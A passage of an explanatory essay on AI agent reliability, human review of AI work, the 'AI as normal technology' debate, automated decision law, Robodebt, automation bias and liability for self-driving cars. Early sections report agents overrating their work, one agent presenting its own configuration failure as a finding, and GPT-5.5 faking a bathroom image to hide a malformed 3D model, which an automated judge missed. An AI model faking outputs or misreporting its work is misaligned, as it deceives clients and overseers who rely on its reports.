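Sehwag's point about reliability has a simple mathematical basis. Suppose a job has $n$ steps, all of which must be right, and an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The agent then completes the job with probability $p^n$. At 99% per step, it completes a 100-step job only about 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it completes the job about 90% of the time. A gain of 0.9 percentage points, which would look small on a test of single steps, more than doubles the number of finished jobs.

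People don't work flawlessly for 100 steps either. They notice mistakes and go back. If an agent detects and repairs a share $r$ of its errors before they do damage, its chance of completing the job becomes:

$$\left[1-(1-p)(1-r)\right]^n$$

| Success at each step | No errors repaired | Half repaired | Nine in ten repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 61% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 95% | 99% |

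An agent that corrects nine in ten of its errors does as well as one that makes a tenth as many errors and corrects none. Errors also tend to cluster in certain jobs, which raises the success rate for a given overall error rate. Suppose each job has 100 steps, and an agent makes no errors in the half of its jobs that suit it but gets 2% of steps wrong in the other half. It still gets 1% of steps wrong overall, but it completes about 57% of its jobs, compared with 37% if errors were equally likely at every step. Its employer would need to know which half a new job belonged to.

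How much of this repair happens depends on whether the agent inspects its work and detects its faults. Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to check its work rigorously, including how its files looked. The share of runs in which it inspected the files rose from 15% to 97%. Black squares, which had spoiled more than half of its PDFs, disappeared. But serious formatting errors in its PowerPoint files fell only from 86% to 64%, so it often failed to fix slides it had inspected.

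Some mistakes also lead an agent to misread the evidence that should expose them. In one of Epoch's tests, Astra set the text length limit too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In this case $r$ was zero, no matter how long Astra spent reviewing its report.

On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that agents overrated their own work and that results improved when a second agent opened the files and sent them back for revision. But the second agent may share the first one's weaknesses. The Center's automated judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom when its actual 3D model was malformed. To catch that, a judge has to open the 3D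 model in the right software and look around, which is the kind of computer work that agents do worst. Even when a judge does catch a problem, it can be too late to undo the damage.

If errors accumulated steadily, long jobs would fail much more often than short ones. METR's 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, depends on a weaker version of this assumption. The best model's horizon has grown from about 50 minutes in March 2025, when METR introduced the measure, to about a work week. If errors occurred at a constant rate, a model with a 40-hour horizon would succeed 90% of the time on tasks of about six hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 35 minutes. METR's own curves don't assume a constant rate, so these last two figures only illustrate how a model that can finish a week-long task can still be unreliable on tasks that take an afternoon.

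On the Remote Labor Index, however, the Center found that success stays flat or rises slightly as projects get longer, and it decided that time horizons did not fit its data. Models still can't do some work that takes a professional little time, such as transcribing music or testing a real-time game, yet they finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. An agent that can't play a game will fail to test it whether the project takes two hours or twenty. The multiplication of small errors is therefore a poor explanation for most failures in this kind of work, though it is a better guide for coding, where longer tasks are harder for models.

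### People working with AI

An employer doesn't need an agent that always succeeds. Patwardhan and colleagues consider a worker who lets a model try first, reviews the result and does the task personally if it is unsatisfactory. If we ignore the model's own time and cost, this saves labour whenever

$$R < wH,$$

where $R$ is the time needed for review, $w$ is the chance that the model's work is acceptable, and $H$ is the time the person would need to do it alone. For a freelance project of 11.5 hours, an automation rate of 2.5% leaves about 17 minutes for review before the attempt becomes a waste of time. At 41.3% the limit is about 4 hours 45 minutes. Evaluators for the index took 11.4 minutes on average, but they had the freelancer's finished version to compare, which a real client wouldn't. GDPval's expert graders took over an hour per comparison. On this estimate, handing such a project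 to the best agent made little sense in 2025 and often does now, even though the agent still fails more than half the time.

Workers may misjudge these savings. In a trial that METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source software they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools of early 2025 are long out of date, so the slowdown no longer shows how AI affects programmers' speed. The misjudgment still matters because employers and forecasters often rely on workers' own estimates of their speed, as one of the AI Futures Project's methods does.

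METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of their own active time to speed up a program for training a model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is a large difference between two models released in the same year. But the pilot used one task with a clear numerical goal, the conditions that suit AI best. Because everyone used AI, the pilot also doesn't show how either group would have compared with people working without it.

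A larger experiment tested AI in breast cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports the full results of this randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Two radiologists normally read each scan there. In the AI group, software scored the scans for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most scans, and two read the riskiest. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group, compared with 73.8% under standard reading, with no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that the radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI.

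Those percentages are the share of cancers found at screening, out of all cancers found at screening or before the next one. They can rise because screening finds more cancers or because fewer are found later. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Together, the figures imply that screening found about 29% more cancers with AI, which accounts for most of the improvement. Some of those extra cancers might never have caused harm, and the trial doesn't show how much the women benefited. Still, it measured what happened to patients, which is a much better basis for a hospital's decision than a model's score on old scans.

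Hinton had expected software that reads scans this well to make radiologists unnecessary. In Sweden, the software spared radiologists much of their reading, but they remained responsible for every result. A hospital could then employ fewer radiologists or screen more women, and nobody can predict which from measurements of the software's accuracy.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor develop this gap between ability and effect into a general theory in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI normal because they see it as a tool people can keep under control, and they expect it to change society over decades, through the same stages as earlier inventions. The label still allows for AI to be important, since they also apply it to electricity and the internet.

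They call the development of new methods, such as large language models, invention. Innovation turns those methods into products, and adoption and diffusion follow as people and organisations start using the products and change how they work. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can go. In mammography, methods for recognising images came first, then screening software, then a trial of 106,000 women, and hospitals still have to decide what to do with the result. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan also separates early adoption from adaptation. Making a simple app with AI is early adoption, while adaptation is a deeper change in what software people expect to have. He also writes that "model evaluation doesn't tell us if products are useful."

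The strength of a new model therefore neither refutes nor supports the thesis. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) suggests that readers who were won over by GPT-5's disappointing launch might have misunderstood the argument. This makes the thesis harder to test, since neither a failed product nor a solved Millennium problem is strong evidence either way. A fair test would be whether large organisations take a few years or several decades to reorganise their work after a new ability appears.

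Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is how far it can change the world. Power depends on money, legal authority and other people's consent. A model might plan a patient's treatment better than a doctor, but it can't prescribe anything unless somebody authorises it. In their picture of a future with far more advanced AI, people and organisations keep control, and exercising it makes up a growing part of human work. Narayanan defended the thesis in October 2026 on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power*. The programme summarises his case as the claim that AI is similar enough to past revolutionary technologies for their history to provide a road map.

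*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Narayanan has himself described a hardly normal future in which chief executives could leave most big decisions to AI. The objection exposes a weakness in the distinction, because people have real authority over a system only if they are able and willing to overrule it. A chief executive who always follows AI's advice keeps the legal power to decide but no longer decides much.

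### Could AI spread faster than earlier technologies?

Software can reach users faster than electricity did, which is the simplest objection to the forecast of slow change. Electricity needed power stations, wires and new machines, while a company can offer a new model to everyone with an internet connection on the day it is ready. But building infrastructure was only part of the delay with electricity. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor, and the big improvements came when they rebuilt their factories around many small ones. Patwardhan and colleagues similarly note that electricity, aeroplanes and computers all needed changes in regulation, culture and procedure before they spread through the economy.

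So far people have taken up AI quickly and reorganised slowly. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026) calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life" and thinks society has more inertia now than in earlier revolutions. Lambert bases this partly on a few weeks away from work, when it would have been easy not to think about AI at all. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) likewise finds that people are adopting generative AI in such an ordinary way that it is boring. But these observations cover only the first few years, and the early adoption of electricity would have looked ordinary too.

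A more serious reply is that AI may remove its own bottlenecks. If firms are slow to redesign their work, an agent could redesign it, write the software that connects old systems and train the staff. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) argues that there is no longer any reason to assume that AI can't do a given human task, including managing other AIs. Developers can pay to record people doing the work, then train the next model on the recordings. On this view, the dispute depends entirely on whether AI can eventually do everything a person can do, but better. If it can, theahura thinks it "almost tautological" that no jobs will remain.

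The Remote Labor Index gives the reply some support, since the best rate rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in little more than a year on work that had seemed far out of reach. Recording people could also plausibly capture some tacit knowledge, but it would work less well where the important part is an unstated reason or a mistake that an expert avoids without noticing. Some bottlenecks are waits rather than tasks. Gommers and colleagues had to wait for cancers to appear between screenings, and no model could have made them appear sooner. The conclusion about jobs isn't a tautology, because an employer also has to consider what the machine costs, whether the law allows it and whether customers want a person.

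Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still expect human and organisational change to limit the pace of AI's impact more than progress in capability does. They now call AI transformative and want evidence on how fast it is spreading, what holds it back and whether it might start to improve itself. Self-improvement would be the hardest of these to reconcile with their thesis.

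### AI research inside the companies

AI research could speed up without wide diffusion. A company that builds AI can use it the same week to write code and run experiments for the next model. It does not need to persuade another organisation, such as a hospital or ministry, to adopt the technology, so the slow stages of the theory almost vanish. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) partly accepts this point. He told a machine learning conference in July that the framework is correct unless there is a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build the next. He takes the possibility seriously but denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

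Google DeepMind has provided evidence both for and against the idea that AI is speeding up its own development. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) gives the figures behind the company's report of no significant speed-up. The company's internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment. However, in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

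People remained involved in 88% of changes, but that percentage doesn't measure how many hours they spent. An engineer who types one sentence of direction counts as involved, and so does one who rewrites half the change. If every change took the same time and people worked on their share as slowly as before, automating the other 12% could speed up coding by only about 14%, since $1/0.88 \approx 1.14$, but we can't tell from the percentage whether those assumptions hold.

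The steady index is better evidence because it measures the outcome. Kavukcuoglu's statement could still be true if AI was helping more and more while each advance became harder to make, so that progress would have slowed without that help. He may also have meant something different, since a lab can release models more often without improving them faster over a year.

Google's report deserves more weight than the interview on whether progress had sped up by October, because it gives a measurement and the company had little commercial reason to play down its pace. The report can't rule out a change in the following weeks. It also doesn't contradict METR's tentative finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, since one company may have found a use for AI in research that the other had not.

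## Decisions made by machines and the human check on them

A program can decide whether somebody gets a loan or owes money to the state with far less ability than these research models have. Banks, employers and benefit offices have automated such decisions for decades, often with simple formulas. Lawmakers have mostly responded by giving people some right to have a human involved, which protects them only if that person can find and correct the machine's mistakes.

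### What counts as an automated decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, state their view and contest the result.

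The rule is hard to apply when one company does the calculation and another acts on it. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a woman who was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and, in broad terms, how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that its customers made the actual decisions. This defence had some basis, because a score only estimates how likely someone is to repay, and a bank can lend to a person with a bad one.

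Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes the ruling as the court's first interpretation of Article 22. The court set three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must significantly affect the person. The judges understood "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automatic. For the third condition, they relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refuse a consumer a loan when the score is too low. Producing a score is therefore itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

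The judges also pointed out that otherwise SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic, because it would not have made the decision, while the bank would have to explain but generally couldn't, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates the score. This is the best argument for the ruling. The drawback is that the court gave no threshold for drawing "strongly" on a score. A score that settles almost every application clearly qualifies, but one that settles two-thirds may not, and an agency may not know how much weight its customers give its scores. The court called Article 22 a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody complains. It returned the case to Wiesbaden, where, as Michalsons explains, the German judges had to decide whether national law authorises this kind of scoring.

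Britain inherited Article 22 but replaced it on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system with safeguards. The law firm Littler notes that the restriction on significant automated decisions now covers only those that use "special category" data, such as health or ethnicity. For the others, an organisation must tell people about the decision and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. The rules apply to decisions made without "meaningful" human involvement, a word that ministers may define further in secondary legislation, according to Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*.

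California's rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision making, according to the definition quoted in Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope*. With exceptions, they give consumers the right to get information about the technology and to opt out of its use. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

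| | EU | UK | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Prohibited, with three exceptions | Allowed with safeguards, stricter for sensitive data | Allowed, with rights to information and to opt out |
| Who must comply | Companies and public bodies | Companies and public bodies | Businesses only |
| Human role that avoids the rules | Enough that the decision isn't "solely" automated | "Meaningful" involvement | A reviewer who understands the output, weighs it with other information and can change the decision |
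| Position in December 2026 | In force since 2018 | In force since February 2026 | Businesses must comply from January 2027 |

The British and Californian safeguards depend more on the people affected, who have to notice the decision, understand that it may be wrong and object. An Australian welfare scheme shows how many people never object.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated system known as Robodebt to recover what it believed were welfare overpayments. The system used no machine learning, and its central calculation was simple division.

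Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. The tax office's records often gave only a total for a longer period, so the system divided the total evenly between the fortnights. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, at A$2,000 a fortnight, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Dividing A$26,000 by 26 gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.

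The resulting debt depends on the benefit rule, and this table uses an invented but typical one. The full payment is $600 a fortnight, and a recipient can earn $150 before losing 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar.

| Per fortnight, while she is out of work | Actual pay | Averaged pay |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due | $600 | $175 |
| Benefit received | $600 | $600 |
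| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $425 |

Over 13 fortnights the false debt comes to $5,525. Robodebt also added a 10% penalty to debts, which would bring the demand to $6,077.50. The woman and her employer had both reported her income correctly. Averaging works only for people with steady earnings, which many people on benefits don't have. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* gives the example of students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year.

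Before Robodebt, the government compared tax and benefit records only to choose files for investigation. Officers examined about 20,000 files a year, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked employers for exact pay records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023), which reproduces the official inquiry's overview, describes the process. A letter told the recipient to go online and explain the difference between the two records. If the recipient didn't reply, or only confirmed the yearly total, the system averaged the income and raised a debt. Nobody warned people that confirming a correct total could have this effect. Some needed five-year-old payslips, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Officials left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters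 to push people online.

In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact, so the department could have expected most debts to be based on averaging. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system. The department was by then sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as officers had previously reviewed in a year.

The inquiry, a royal commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 and called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few months later did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, officials gave it a false explanation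 of the legal advice, and it concluded that the system followed the law. The government abandoned debts based only on averaging in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the method were unlawful.

According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully demanded at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of them fell into severe debt or went without food. The royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide, and it knew of another death that appeared to result from one of the letters. Robodebt also lost money. The commission estimated that it cost $971 million and saved $406 million, figures the prime minister read out in *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*.

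The government promised to refund what it had collected. In 2020 it agreed to pay a further $112 million to settle a class action, which the Federal Court approved in June 2021. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reported that a judge approved an additional settlement of $548.5 million in June 2026, including $475 million for about 125,000 claimants. That averages $3,800 per claimant. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported in September that the payments were due before the end of 2026.

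The judge in the 2021 case saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known Robodebt was unlawful, and preferred to see it as a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy. Later evidence suggests this was too generous to some of them. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) investigated six people and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled other officials while they prepared the Cabinet proposal, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. The Commission referred neither for prosecution because it did not have enough evidence that would be admissible in a criminal court.

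The Robodebt system did what officials had designed it to do, so it had not escaped human control. Automation allowed them to repeat one mistake hundreds of thousands of times without an officer questioning each file. The University of Sydney's *The ghost of robodebt* (2025) describes a larger case of unlawful welfare debts in Australia, worth $4.31 billion and affecting almost three million people.

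### Humans in the loop

The usual remedy is to put a "human in the loop", a person who reviews the machine's output before it takes effect. The Dutch childcare benefits affair is a warning about this remedy, because the system already included human review. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the Dutch tax authority used a model trained on past cases to score benefit applications for the risk of error or fraud. The model treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor. An official manually reviewed the applications with the highest scores but received no information about why the model had flagged them.

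The tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and often demanded a whole year's benefit back over a small error such as a missing signature. The government resigned in January 2021, and the Australian opposition politician Bill Shorten (2021) contrasted it with his own country's ministers. People had created the harsh recovery rule, and the model influenced which parents it affected. Because an official came between the model's score and the repayment demand, the authority could have argued that its decisions weren't "solely" automated. After the SCHUFA ruling, the success of that argument would depend on how strongly officials relied on the score.

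Even a well-informed reviewer may accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) studied it in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, using a simulated flight task. Some participants had a computer aid that was usually right, and the others had only the instruments. Those with the aid more often missed problems that it failed to report. They also followed its wrong recommendations when fully reliable instruments contradicted them.

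Experts are also prone to automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
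|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted bad advice better, but they still got more than half of those scans wrong. This is consistent with the Swedish screening trial, in which radiologists working with AI found more cancers, because software that is nearly always right can improve the overall result even if its users rarely catch its mistakes. The experiment used a much higher rate of wrong suggestions than would be acceptable in a screening programme, so it measures how well people catch errors rather than how many patients those errors would harm.

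Some of this may be deference to advice in general. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. People were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second experiment, they followed advice from either source more readily when it matched stereotypes about a group. This pattern did not appear in the third experiment, which tested civil servants shortly after the childcare affair. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, overseers can improve, though it would be unwise to rely on scandals for this. It makes little difference to the person whose case is under review whether the reviewer defers to machines in particular or to advice of any kind.

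### The dispute over human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials be able to overrule the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" human input. Green found little evidence that people can do what any of these policies require. He also argues that the policies do harm by making it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms. An agency can point to the human reviewer as a safeguard, and when something goes wrong, the reviewer takes the blame instead of the people who chose the system.

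Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the justification before the agency went ahead. But agencies rarely have to prove that their existing human procedures work, so the requirement could protect a bad manual process from a better automated one. A fair version would require the same evidence for both.

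The EU's AI Act goes further than the GDPR in stating what an overseer should be able to do. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used for credit, recruitment and public benefits. Their makers must design them so that the people assigned to oversee them can:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
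- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has delayed them.

The second item on the list, telling reviewers about automation bias, is the weakest. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the research and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent this bias. Telling reviewers about it is cheap and probably harmless, but an organisation that does only this has little reason to expect better decisions.

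Four conditions seem necessary for a real check. The first is time. Spending one hour reviewing each of Robodebt's 20,000 weekly notices would have taken about 570 full-time officers, and the scheme's expected savings depended on not employing them. Reviewers also need information, including the reasons for the output, which the Dutch officials lacked, and evidence from outside the system. An officer who saw only the averaged income in the example above would have found no error in the arithmetic.

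Reviewers need the authority to change the result and must be able to use it without being punished. Bill Shorten praised Colleen Taylor, a frontline worker who took her concerns about Robodebt to the head of the department, yet the scheme continued. Penalties can be subtle. An official who wrongly overrules the machine is personally responsible for the mistake, whereas one who follows it can blame the system. Targets for cases closed per day also discourage officials from overruling the machine. California's test of human involvement covers information and authority but does not explicitly guarantee time for review or protection from penalties.

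An agency can test whether its reviewers are effective by inserting cases with known errors and counting how many they catch, as Dratsch and colleagues did. A reviewer who catches 90 of 100 such errors is a safeguard, while one who catches 20 mostly adds delay. The agency must remove the planted errors before they affect anybody. How often reviewers overrule the machine is a worse measure, because if the machine is wrong in 2% of cases, a perfect reviewer would overrule it 2% of the time, but so would one who overruled a random 2% of cases, almost always wrongly.

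### The case for automation

A bad automated system can still be better than the people it replaces. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants while another in the same court granted it to 88%. Differences between the cases probably don't explain much of the gap. A program with fixed rules would at least treat identical applications the same way, though it could make the same mistake on all of them.

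People are also biased, and their biases are hard to detect. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent fictitious CVs to American employers and found that applicants with typically white names received about 50% more replies than equally qualified applicants with typically Black names. They needed thousands of CVs to establish this. An auditor with access to hiring software can submit the same CV under two names and compare the results in minutes. This test won't reveal every kind of discrimination, because other details, such as an address, may stand in for race, but it is much easier than any test we have for a hiring manager.

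American bail hearings provide the strongest evidence against a universal right to human review. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation about releasing defendants before trial. When they overruled it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Some judges therefore use discretion well, but giving everyone the power to overrule can lower the average quality of decisions. Accuracy isn't all that matters in a bail hearing, however, because a defendant may reasonably want to put their case to someone who can be moved by it and who has to answer for the result.

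Human review also delays payments to people who are entitled to them. One compromise is to let machines approve claims but require a person to confirm each refusal. Reviewers then spend their time on the decisions most likely to hurt somebody, though a benefit that the machine grants by mistake may later become a real debt. For income-tested benefits, it is often better to fix the data. A program no more complicated than Robodebt would have calculated the woman's benefit correctly from her actual pay in each fortnight.

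### Checks before and after the decision

Other safeguards can provide much of the protection that people expect from a human in the loop. Testing, for example, can stop a bad system before it affects anyone. Australian officers had already established the true earnings in thousands of old files, so the department could have run the averaging formula on a sample and counted the false debts. Instead, according to the extracts in barnoldlaw, it launched the online system nationally without properly evaluating the pilot, and left user testing of the screens until the following year.

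Giving people the reasons for a decision helps them find errors that a test missed. Robodebt's notices did not explain how the system had calculated the debt. If the notice had included the sentence "We have assumed that you earned $1,000 in every fortnight," the woman in the example could have seen the mistake at once. Machine-learning models are harder to explain, but the EU's Court of Justice has set a standard for explaining their decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), it ruled that a person who was refused a phone contract because of an automated credit assessment was entitled to an intelligible account of how the company had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

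An appeal lets someone independent correct a decision, but only for the person who brings it, and the faulty rule can stay in place for everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended that Australia's review tribunal publish important welfare decisions and that the benefits agency alert senior officials to significant ones. Someone also has to count successful appeals, because ten on the same ground should be treated as evidence about the system.

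Auditors can examine the whole system without waiting for complaints. The Ombudsman's 2017 investigation was an audit of this kind, and it failed because the Ombudsman depended on information from the department under investigation. The royal commission recommended that officials be legally required to assist such investigations and that powers to obtain information be strengthened. It also wanted agencies to make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and asked the government to consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The Australian Government accepted every recommendation, at least in principle, in its *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, though accepting the one on the audit body committed it only to considering such a body.

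## Permission and liability for machines that act on their own

Nobody can review a driverless car's decision to brake before the car brakes, whereas a benefits officer can hold back a letter until somebody has checked it. Most of the control over such machines therefore has to come earlier, when someone decides whether to allow them on the road, or later, when someone stops them or pays for the damage.

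### The responsibility gap

Traditionally, the maker or operator of a machine answers for what it does. In 2004 Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that this breaks down with machines that learn:

1. People are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they are able to predict it.
2. The maker and operator of a learning machine are in principle unable to predict what it will do.
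3. It is therefore wrong to hold them morally responsible or legally liable for it.

Matthias thought it unrealistic to stop using such machines, which leaves harms that nobody answers for. This is the responsibility gap.

The second premise is true of single events but not of averages. The robotaxi company Waymo can't predict where its next crash will happen, but it can estimate how many crashes to expect in a million miles. It puts its cars on the road knowing this, so it is reasonable to hold the company accountable for that choice.

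The legal half of the conclusion is wrong, because courts often make people pay for harm they could not foresee. An employer pays for a delivery driver's carelessness, and a manufacturer may pay for a defective product even after taking every precaution. Lawyers call this strict liability, meaning liability without fault. Legislators can also rule out the excuse directly, as California did with AB 316. Since January 2026, the statute has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still present evidence about what was foreseeable, so Matthias's point can affect some cases.

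The moral half of the argument is more convincing. If a driverless car kills someone even though every engineer was careful, a court can order compensation, but there may be nobody who deserves punishment. The same can happen with a human driver, for example when a child runs out in front of someone who is driving carefully.

### Moral crumple zones

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes the opposite error, in which people blame a human who had little control over an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator". An Observer column, also titled *Moral crumple zones*, applies the idea to the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France jet and the safety driver of an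 Uber test car.

A self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road but had been streaming a television programme on a phone. Uber's software never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian, partly because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking and cut the crew from two people to one. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

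Vasquez was partly to blame, so this isn't a pure example of Elish's idea. But people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works, and Uber chose to rely on one person to do it alone. The law readily assigned responsibility, but arguably to the wrong person, or at least to too few people.

### Levels of driving automation

How much the person in a car must do depends on the car's level of automation. The usual scale for these levels comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body.

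| Level | What the car does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brakes briefly in an emergency | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | Do the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watch the road all the time |
| 3 | Drives itself in certain conditions | Take over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives itself in certain conditions, and stops safely if it can't continue | Nothing, in those conditions |
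| 5 | Drives itself anywhere a person could | Nothing |

Waymo's robotaxis are at level 4. A car at this level may drive itself under certain conditions, such as on particular streets or in particular weather, which engineers call its operational design domain.

Moral crumple zones are most likely at levels 2 and 3, where the car does most of the driving but a person is still responsible for its failures. But courts can divide the blame. In August 2025 a Florida jury found a Tesla driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal 2019 crash. The driver had been using Autopilot, a level 2 system, and reaching for a dropped phone. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages.

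### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain has assigned responsibility in advance. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car counts as self-driving only if the government has authorised it and a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", has taken responsibility for how it drives. Ministers must set safety principles aimed at making these cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

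While the car drives itself, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge". Prosecutors can't charge that person if the car speeds or runs a red light, but they must still insure the car and keep it roadworthy. If a car needs no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee its journeys.

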